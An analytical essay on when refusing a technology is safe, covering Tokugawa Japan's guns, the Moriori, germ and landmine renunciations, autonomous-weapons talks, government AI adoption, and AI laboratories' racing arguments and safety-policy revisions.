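Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers for a civil war between regional lords. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who took power in 1603, then led the country back to the sword. In Perrin's account, they concentrated gun-making in one town from 1607, required official permission for each order, and gradually ordered fewer guns.

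The shoguns wanted to prevent another civil war, and a lord without guns was less likely to start one. Perrin gives other reasons too. Japan's large warrior class saw the sword as a mark of honour and resented a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. Many Japanese distrusted foreign ideas, especially Christianity. The islands were also hard to invade, so their rulers could safely neglect guns.

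The shogun's rivals at home had little chance to take advantage of this, because he controlled the main workshops and could punish any lord who built up an arsenal. European armies replaced matchlocks with flintlocks and later with rifles, but few Europeans came near Japan. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese in the 1630s and afterwards allowed no Europeans to trade except the Dutch, whom it confined to a small island at Nagasaki.

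After putting down a large rebellion in 1637–38, in which both sides used guns, Japan had about two centuries of peace. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed four American warships into the bay below the shogun's capital and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate could not fight them off. Over the next five years it signed treaties that gave up control of Japan's tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. Anger at these treaties helped bring down the shogunate in 1868. The new government bought and copied Western weapons so effectively that Japan defeated Russia in 1905. Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

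Other historians reply that Japan restricted guns but never gave them up. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes them as ordinary farm equipment, which villagers used to scare off deer and wild boar. In 1687 the shogunate surveyed the guns in the country's villages and tightened its rules on who could use them, which would have been unnecessary if few guns had remained. Lords also kept guns in their armouries, and some samurai continued to study gunnery. On this view, guns were seldom used in battle because Japan was almost always at peace.

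Perrin hoped that the story would encourage people who wanted to give up nuclear weapons. If his critics are right, it is much less encouraging, because the shogun did not disarm while his enemies stayed armed. He kept the strongest army and limited everyone else's weapons, and the ocean helped protect Japan from foreign attack. Under those conditions, the shogunate could let its guns become outdated over two hundred years. This left later shoguns vulnerable when steamships made the ocean easier to cross.

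### The Moriori

The Moriori are a Polynesian people whose ancestors settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, some five centuries ago. They refused to kill one another. Their case differs from the others because they refused violence with any weapon, rather than a particular tool. According to their tradition, an ancestor called Nunuku-whenua ended a period of bloodshed by forbidding killing for ever. Men could settle a quarrel by fighting with poles about as thick as a thumb, but had to stop when anyone drew blood.

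The law also made sense on small, cold islands where feuds could have endangered a population of about 2,000. It worked for centuries, while everyone the Moriori met was bound by it.

In November and December 1835, about 900 Māori from the Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama tribes arrived on a British ship whose captain they had forced to carry them. They brought muskets and experience from a long series of wars in New Zealand. As they began to occupy the land, some 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. Younger men argued that Nunuku had never meant his law for such a situation. Two elders, Tapata and Torea, answered that the law was a sacred obligation they could not set aside to save themselves. The men resolved to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources.

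The newcomers attacked before the Moriori could make the offer. They killed perhaps 300 people and enslaved the rest. Disease and ill-treatment then killed most of the survivors, and by 1862 only 101 of about 1,600 Moriori were left. In 1870 a New Zealand court awarded more than 97% of the land to the Māori. The Moriori survived as a people, although New Zealand schools taught for generations that they had not. Michael King's *Moriori* (1989) did much to correct that error. In 2021 their descendants won a settlement from the government that included an apology and NZ$18 million.

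An early attack by the Moriori might have succeeded, because they outnumbered the invaders by nearly two to one and the first shipload landed weak and ill after a crowded voyage. But few Moriori had ever fought to kill, and more armed Māori could have followed, so it is uncertain whether fighting would have saved them. Historians also debate how strictly the Moriori had kept the law in earlier centuries.

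We can therefore learn little from this case about whether a group should adopt a new technology, because muskets would have been useless to the Moriori unless they had also been willing to shoot people. Here the fifth premise of the argument for adoption fails completely, since the Moriori could not have used the weapon without giving up what they were defending. The elders understood that they might lose and chose to keep the law. Their defeat does not prove that they were wrong. Others may still think that the elders should have set aside a law made to protect lives when keeping it led to so many deaths.

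### Four conditions

The cases turned out so differently mainly because of four conditions. For comparison, the Ottoman row in the table is based on the assumption that the state did hold printing back.

| Who refused | Contact with rivals | Power to enforce the refusal | How quickly losses became permanent | Chance of catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic writers | Constant, often in the same town | Weak, since other cities printed what one banned | Within a decade or two in many cities | Partial |
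| Ottoman sultans | Close, through trade and war | Disputed | Slowly, if at all | Good, though late |
| Tokugawa shoguns | Slight until 1853 | Strong at home, none abroad | Not for two centuries | Good |
| The Moriori | None with armed invaders until 1835 | Strong among themselves, none over the invaders | Within weeks | None |

A group can safely refuse a tool for a long time if no rival can reach it, or if it can stop every rival within reach from using the tool. The shogun had both advantages. The Moriori had only distance, and once outsiders reached them, their agreement with one another did not protect them from people who had never joined it. Duke Georg had soldiers and courts, but he ruled only part of the market, and printers in the next territory could replace his own.

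Once a rival has the tool and can use it, a group's prospects depend mostly on whether it can catch up before its losses become permanent. Japan needed decades to build a modern army and navy, but Perry came back for his answer after seven months. Japan kept its independence largely because the Americans wanted ports and trade and had no plan to conquer it, whereas the people who landed on the Chatham Islands wanted the land. A group that counts on catching up later therefore also depends on what its rivals want in the meantime.

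The six-person charity could learn to use a chatbot in a week or two, so it can refuse for most of the year and still change its mind before the council votes on the data centre. A newspaper can reopen its site to crawlers in a minute, but winning back readers may take years. Refusing is most dangerous when catching up requires rare skills or expensive equipment. Outside protection can also make up for weakness. Some modern states give up a weapon under an ally's guarantee, and the Amish can limit their technology because the United States defends the land they live on.

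Four cases are too few to prove any of this, and they are not a fair sample, because people remember refusals that ended in conquest or schism and forget those that made no difference. Suppose 100 groups refuse a new tool, and refusing ruins 10 of them and makes no difference to the other 90. If historians write about eight of the ruined groups and three of the others, readers will see ruin in eight of 11 cases, or 73%, when the true rate is 10%.

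Some of the forgotten refusals were good decisions. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner, partly because of its noise and cost. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but airlines flew only 14 of them, while Boeing, which was to have built the American version, led the market with slower aircraft. Few people now cite this as a case of a country declining a technology its rivals had. Harmful refusals can be forgotten too, since a small group destroyed by its refusal may leave no records. But the Ottoman ban suggests that the bias is usually towards stories of disaster, because later writers look for a refusal to explain an empire's decline and sometimes cite one that never happened.

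## States that hold back

A government can fall behind in using AI without deciding to. Its tax office may run on software from the 1990s, its lawyers may take two years to approve a chatbot, and its programmers may leave for better-paid jobs. These problems can weaken a state as much as renouncing a weapon or a line of research can, but no rival will offer anything in return for them. A renunciation, by contrast, is a public promise that other states can exploit or match with promises of their own.

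### Governments that fall behind

In a paper for Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, Lizka Vaintrob argues that the US federal government is falling dangerously far behind the private sector in adopting AI (*The AI Adoption Gap*, 2025). Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. Within the government, the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of AI contracts, which left few for the civilian agencies that would have to oversee the technology.

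Vaintrob worries mainly that AI could create new dangers faster than officials can understand them, and that companies could start doing consequential things with AI that regulators can't follow without AI tools of their own. Suppose a regulator can check 1,000 safety filings a month, and companies send it 1,000. If AI lets the companies send 3,000, the regulator checks only a third of them, even though its staff work as well as before. It can't catch up quickly, because it needs time to buy systems, train people and put its data in order.

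Vaintrob also expects the gap to widen, partly because a fixed delay matters more as AI improves faster. Whether it widens depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose capability doubles every year and the government is two years behind. When companies are at 4, the government is at 1, and a year later they are at 8 and 2. The difference has grown from 3 to 6, but the ratio is still four to one. Only the ratio counts in the contest model, so the government's share would stay at 20%. That share would keep falling only if the delay lengthened or progress outpaced steady doubling. The absolute difference matters more if the government's older tools can't handle some dangers at all.

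If the gap does widen, Vaintrob fears one of two outcomes. The first is a collapse of state capacity, in which the government becomes largely ineffective and AI companies are left to regulate themselves. Vaintrob suggests preparing private or foreign substitutes for key government functions in case this happens. The second is a rushed late adoption, in which a crisis or a sudden change of priorities pushes agencies to install powerful systems with little testing and perhaps only one or two suppliers to choose from. Vaintrob proposes preparing for this with emergency teams of experts whom the government could borrow, and a few light safeguards that would stay in place despite the rush.

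Critics reply that governments mostly lack the will to regulate AI, and that giving officials chatbots won't change that. Officials who depend on a company's model may even become less willing to restrict that company. Critics add that revenue from government purchases could speed up AI development, and that a more capable government can also do its citizens more harm. There is also little evidence that gradual adoption is safer than rapid adoption, though the idea sounds plausible.

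The point about revenue seems the weakest of these, since private customers and investors supply most of the companies' money. Dependence is a more serious problem, and Vaintrob lists it among the risks of adoption. An agency can reduce it by employing people who can compare suppliers and switch between them. The point about political will is correct but incomplete, because a legislature that found the will would still need an agency able to enforce its laws.

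Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) provides partial evidence that the federal government is expanding its use of AI. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, 69% more than a year earlier and five times as many as in 2023. Some of the increase probably came from clearer reporting instructions, and a list of uses doesn't show how much each one helped or whether companies were moving faster still.

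The growth was very uneven. Large agencies reported an average of 211 uses each, and small ones reported five. Among uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were still at the pilot stage or earlier. A small regulator could therefore be as far behind as Vaintrob fears even while the federal total climbs.

Haste is already a problem in places, even without a crisis. Agencies must describe how they test and monitor any "high-impact" use of AI, meaning one that forms the main basis for a decision, but more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information. Agencies may still have run the tests, but the gaps make that hard to check. Outside contractors were also involved in 72% of the deployed uses whose origins agencies disclosed. The government advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and the study's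 publication in April 2026, which leaves it poorly placed to avoid the dependence that critics warn about.

### Giving up germ weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. There was no treaty yet, and Nixon asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) describes the policy review behind the decision. Germs work slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. The United States could already deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also cheap, so perfecting them risked showing poorer countries how to threaten a superpower.

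This was close to the game of harmony, in which refusing is best whatever the other side does. That was fortunate, because the Soviet Union did not follow. It signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe this in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Some of the scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

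The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Inspections might have exposed it sooner, but not easily, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines and for weapons.

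The United States gave up its germ weapons, but the Soviet Union, its main rival, kept building them and pulled far ahead. As far as anyone can tell, this did the United States very little harm. Its nuclear weapons still deterred attacks on itself and on allies that also had no germ weapons. A larger American stock of anthrax would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox, though vaccines might have. No major war tested the decision to give up germ weapons, and it could have looked much worse if deterrence had failed.

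### Taking landmines back

Anti-personnel mines are far more useful to a small country with a long border than to other countries. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning these mines, which keep killing civilians long after a war ends. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines.

Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have all left the Ottawa Treaty (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia and cited the worsening security situation. Finland plans to buy a million new mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028 (Zaghloul, *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, 2026). It intends to make them domestically (Newdick, *Finland To Build A Million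 Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, 2026).

Finland reversed its acceptance of the ban on mines mainly because it came to see them as more useful. FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From expendable to indispensable"), a study by Sweden's defence research agency, attributes both the earlier acceptance and the reversal to several causes, including political shifts in Finland and the United States and Finland's own population and economy. The most important was a new view of Russian strategy and tactics, drawn from the war in Ukraine. Verification had little to do with the reversal, because Russia had never promised not to lay mines and nobody needed inspectors to discover that it was laying them in Ukraine.

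Allied protection did not keep Finland in the treaty. Finland gave up mines when it was outside NATO and took them back two years after joining. A country with a Russian border of more than 1,300 kilometres may still want to slow an invader until its allies arrive, especially if it is unsure how much help the Americans will send. Norway, a founding member of NATO with a much shorter Russian border, decided in 2025 to stay in the treaty. Finland's decision also creates difficulties for its allies. Sweden interprets the treaty strictly, so FOI expects trouble when Swedish and Finnish troops have to fight together.

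The treaty's exit rule probably encouraged the five to leave early. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. A government that fears an invasion therefore has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, which was already at war, says it has "suspended" the treaty, but Global Rift reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty doesn't allow this.

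Finland's restraint seems to have cost it a good deal of money and left it without mines for some years, but it lost no territory. It would have been far worse off if Russia had invaded before the new mines were ready. Returning to mines will also do harm, much of it to civilians. Mines and other explosives left by wars killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). More than 150 states still belong to the treaty, but few of them border a country with an army like Russia's.

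### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Such weapons resemble land mines more than biological weapons, because they are useful to armies and a state that gave them up would struggle to check whether others had. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could let a drone that needed human approval one day attack without it the next.

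In November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters halfway through the conference. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened, although a clear majority had backed it. The article appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. By Thursday evening, the proposal's main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday afternoon it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand. Around two o'clock on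 Saturday morning, the text proposed only to negotiate an "instrument", though one that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia still objected. By half past three, the prohibitions were gone and "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate".

The states agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States. Both governments had already voiced their opposition in September, according to Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026).

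The willing states could write their own treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did after talks under the same convention disappointed them. The treaty would be stricter, and Russia could not veto it, but Russia would not be bound by it either. Ireland or New Zealand could sign at little risk, but Poland or Estonia would face the choice they have just made over mines. A treaty can still influence states outside it. The United States never joined the landmine ban, yet Presidents Obama and Biden restricted American use of the mines to the Korean peninsula. That influence was limited and depended on who was president.

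Delay also has a downside, because states find it easier to give up a weapon before their armies have built their plans around it. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

### Whether haste makes a state stronger

Governments that refuse to hold back usually say they can't risk falling behind. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that this talk of an arms race makes the state less safe. Khlaaf and Myers West, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, object that AI companies use the race with China to justify lower safety standards for military AI than armed forces would accept for other equipment.

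Khlaaf and Myers West compare the AI industry with the nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found the formal study of risk during the Cold War. He separated the engineers' task of estimating how likely a technology is to kill people from society's task of deciding, through its elected institutions, how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now do both tasks, and that they have loosened terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" until the terms no longer guarantee much.

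If they are right, a state that rushes AI into its defences may give its enemies a new way to attack it. A model that misidentifies targets one time in 50 under normal conditions might do so far more often once an opponent learns how to trigger these errors. The first premise of the argument for adoption, that AI gives a real advantage, would then be false for that use.

The comparison is less reassuring because the American government exposed soldiers and civilians to fallout from weapons tests during the same arms race, so strict limits for power stations did not prevent recklessness elsewhere. The paper also doubted, in April 2025, whether AI helps armed forces at all. Brookings has since noted a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used Claude in its raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has since fought the Pentagon over limits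 on military use. The report shows that commanders wanted the tool, but not how much it helped or how safe it was. It also doesn't resolve the paper's main complaint, which is about who decides how much risk is acceptable.

### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain has world-class AI researchers, but it is unlikely to build the most powerful AI before the United States or China. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to conclude while Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The British Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four aims:

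- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of this would require a state to stop building anything, so it is not a renunciation. The third aim comes closest to verification, but experts could check whether a laboratory had followed its procedures and still be unable to say whether its AI was under control. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

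The politics may be even harder. The G20 also works by consensus, so the United States and China could each weaken the text as Russia did in Geneva. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which recounts Politico's reporting in Greek, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

Burnham wants Britain to act as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). Britain's record may not help, because it was not among the fifty states that called in October for a strict mandate to negotiate on autonomous weapons, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports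 that Britain is also putting international agreement before an AI law of its own, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting protects British companies from rules their rivals don't face. But if the talks fail, Britain will have neither an agreement nor a law, and it will have asked other countries to accept limits it had not put into its own law.

### What a middle-sized state can gain or lose

A state like Britain would give up little by staying out of the race to build the most powerful AI. If it supplied 2% of the world's effort, the contest model would give it a 2% chance of winning. If the winner has a 10% chance of losing control, the state's chance of winning safely is 1.8%. If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning safely would be good, the state would do equally well by persuading the leaders to take precautions that cut that risk from 10% to 9.8%. These figures are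 invented, and the leaders may ignore the advice, but the advice would only have to reduce the risk slightly to be worth more than a small chance of winning.

However, a state can only give useful advice if it has people who understand the newest models and can test them. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries, and its evaluations to AI companies. A government that avoided AI altogether could not make that offer. But the institute's influence depends on companies agreeing to give it access, because Britain has no dedicated AI law to compel them.

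Refusing AI in its own defences would harm such a state much more, because attackers would still target its ministries. In late November 2026 someone attacked the computers of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The Prime Minister's Office says the speed and nature of the attack suggest the attackers used AI, though investigators had not finished their work. Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's defences, and the government had already set aside another £500 million for purposes that include testing advanced AI and AI-powered cyber defence. This response is a small example of the pressure that Vaintrob expects a crisis to create, although ordering a review is very different from rushing to automate.

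Weapons are a harder case, because what a state can safely give up depends on its neighbours. Zaghloul asks how Finland can press for global control of AI while it orders a million mines. The two policies can be consistent, because Finland wants an AI rule that would bind everyone, and the mine rule it abandoned never bound Russia. Finland could take the same approach to autonomous weapons by promising to refuse them only as long as its enemies do. Many states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological warfare on similar terms, reserving the right to retaliate in kind. Such a promise protects a state only if it can obtain the weapons in time once an enemy stops refusing them. Finland will wait until 2028 for its first new mines, so a state that gives up autonomous drones would be wise to keep the factories and engineers that could produce them.

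## Laboratories founded to build AI ahead of less careful rivals

A state like Britain can stay out of the race to build the most powerful AI and try to make those in it more careful, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic chose to join. They expected somebody to build very powerful AI whatever they did, and they did not trust those most likely to do it. Some groups use AI because their rivals do, and the founders applied the same reasoning to building it.

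### What the founders wrote

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. In June Altman added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed. That December they and several others announced OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against the company. Altman did not discuss in either message how Google would react to a new competitor.

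OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that a safety group that stayed far behind the leaders might study the wrong systems, because some of the worst dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and some methods of controlling AI work only on large models. Anthropic conceded that research on advanced models could also hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

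In Claude's constitution, a 2026 statement of how the model should behave and why, Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave that position to others. The company calls this "a calculated bet" and admits that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure.

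### The four premises

The bet depends on four claims.

1. Powerful AI is coming anyway.
2. A careful builder at the front improves safety research, industry norms and policy.
3. Its presence adds little speed.
4. It stays careful under pressure.

Even if the first claim is true and AI is coming anyway, it might arrive years later without the laboratories that use this argument.

The other three depend on one another. Suppose that without the careful laboratory, whoever wins the race has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The careful laboratory has a one-in-four chance of winning, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it won. If joining the race changes nothing else, the overall risk falls to 17.5% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20%). But a new competitor may also speed up the race, leaving everyone less time for safety work. If that adds more than 2.5 percentage points to every laboratory's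 risk, the overall risk is higher than if the careful laboratory had stayed out.

In general, the laboratory lowers the overall risk only if its presence adds less than q(r₁ − r₂) to everyone's risk, where q is its chance of winning, r₁ is its rivals' risk and r₂ is its own. If competition weakens its precautions and raises its own risk to 18%, that limit falls to half a percentage point. Safety research or norms that rivals copy would raise the limit. All these figures are invented, but they show that a laboratory can be more careful than every competitor and still increase the overall risk by existing.

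### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gave outsiders a way to check whether it was staying careful. The company sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model crossed a set capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put the next level of safeguards in place, or stop if it couldn't. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the original commitment as one "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

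The policy's 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were racing recklessly towards catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote also allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections, so the policy did not commit Anthropic to stopping regardless of what rivals did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic now keeps one list of precautions it plans to take whatever others do and another of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. It tries to promote the industry-wide measures but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

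Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) bases its reasoning on a collective action problem. Under this reasoning, the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

If five laboratories each independently add a 2% chance of catastrophe, the combined risk is 9.6%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to 7.8%. Each laboratory can therefore truthfully say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place, which is why Anthropic wants rules that cover them all. But lowering the chance of a catastrophe by 1.8 percentage points would still be an enormous benefit, so the argument for continuing also depends on the claim that a pause makes the others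 more dangerous or gives up something valuable.

Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It had met its third safety level, activated in May 2025, alone and without an unreasonable burden. It expected the higher levels to be much harder. They might have required protecting its models from theft by the most capable states. The research organisation RAND considers this currently impossible and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It therefore withdrew the promise before keeping it became a heavy burden.

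### What Anthropic will do if its rivals are careful

An appendix to the policy replaces the old promise with conditional commitments, which bind only if competitors are in a certain position.

| Situation | Condition | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
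| Rivals are careful | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can "make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained" | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| A rival has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could copy it at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost" | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

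In the second case, Anthropic behaves like a player in a stag hunt, holding back if the others do. This condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every competitor. If Anthropic had four competitors and each independently had a 70% chance of being able to make such an argument, all four would manage it only about 24% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them.

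None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with a careless competitor. Its founding argument describes this same situation, in which the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

The commitments to delay also apply only to highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration likely. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not meet the second test if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it enough to keep overall progress steady.

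Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. The April revision made clear that the company may also pause in other circumstances, and Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" doing so if that would make its models safer. Anthropic could already pause without a policy, so the statement shows its intentions but does not bind the company.

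Other parts of the new policy do add constraints. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It can still decide to go ahead partly because rivals would create similar dangers anyway, but it must then explain publicly how its models compare with theirs and what it did to seek regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help govern it, must both approve the report.

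### Whether the policy worked

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its safety policy, it credited the policy with three successes. The policy had pushed its staff to build better safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The third safety level had proved workable. And within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, which later informed laws in California and New York and codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

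The first two successes are mostly about Anthropic itself. The third is the best evidence that a careful laboratory can influence its rivals, but the British government asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so OpenAI and DeepMind might have written theirs without Anthropic's example. Also, most of the laws Anthropic mentions require companies to publish and follow a plan, which is much less restrictive than requiring them to stop.

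Anthropic openly acknowledged the failures. It had hoped that when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had moved slowly.

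Critics see the change as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, treated it as a matter of trust, since a company that drops one commitment gives outsiders less reason to rely on the next. Chris Painter of METR, which tests AI models, told *Time* that he could understand the decision but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm because no fixed threshold forces a halt.

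Defenders reply that the old promise had become misleading. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision inside Anthropic, thinks it was a mistake to commit so specifically to safeguards for models that nobody yet understood. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new reports still largely rely on what Anthropic says about itself.

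Both sides have a point, because Anthropic was honest about abandoning a commitment that people had relied on. For the fourth premise, though, the criticism matters more. A promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would put a company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic dropped its promise because it expected to be in that position. This doesn't show that the company has become careless, and its refusal to give up limits on military use when the Pentagon pressed it is evidence that it can keep a commitment under pressure. But its future caution now depends more on its managers' judgement at the time, which is what competition is most likely to affect.

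### OpenAI stops twice

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise, OpenAI stopped some of its training without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons: a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models, and early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework.

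Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to secure and test its research systems. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI announced the pause after it ended, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, as were a significant number of experiments with Astra.

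Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI described the cost of the security work as great but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

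The mood changed within weeks. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and that Altman backed him and promised to match a commitment Anthropic had made on outside evaluators. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman acknowledged a greater focus on safety would have a downside but thought it worth accepting to keep confidence in American companies.

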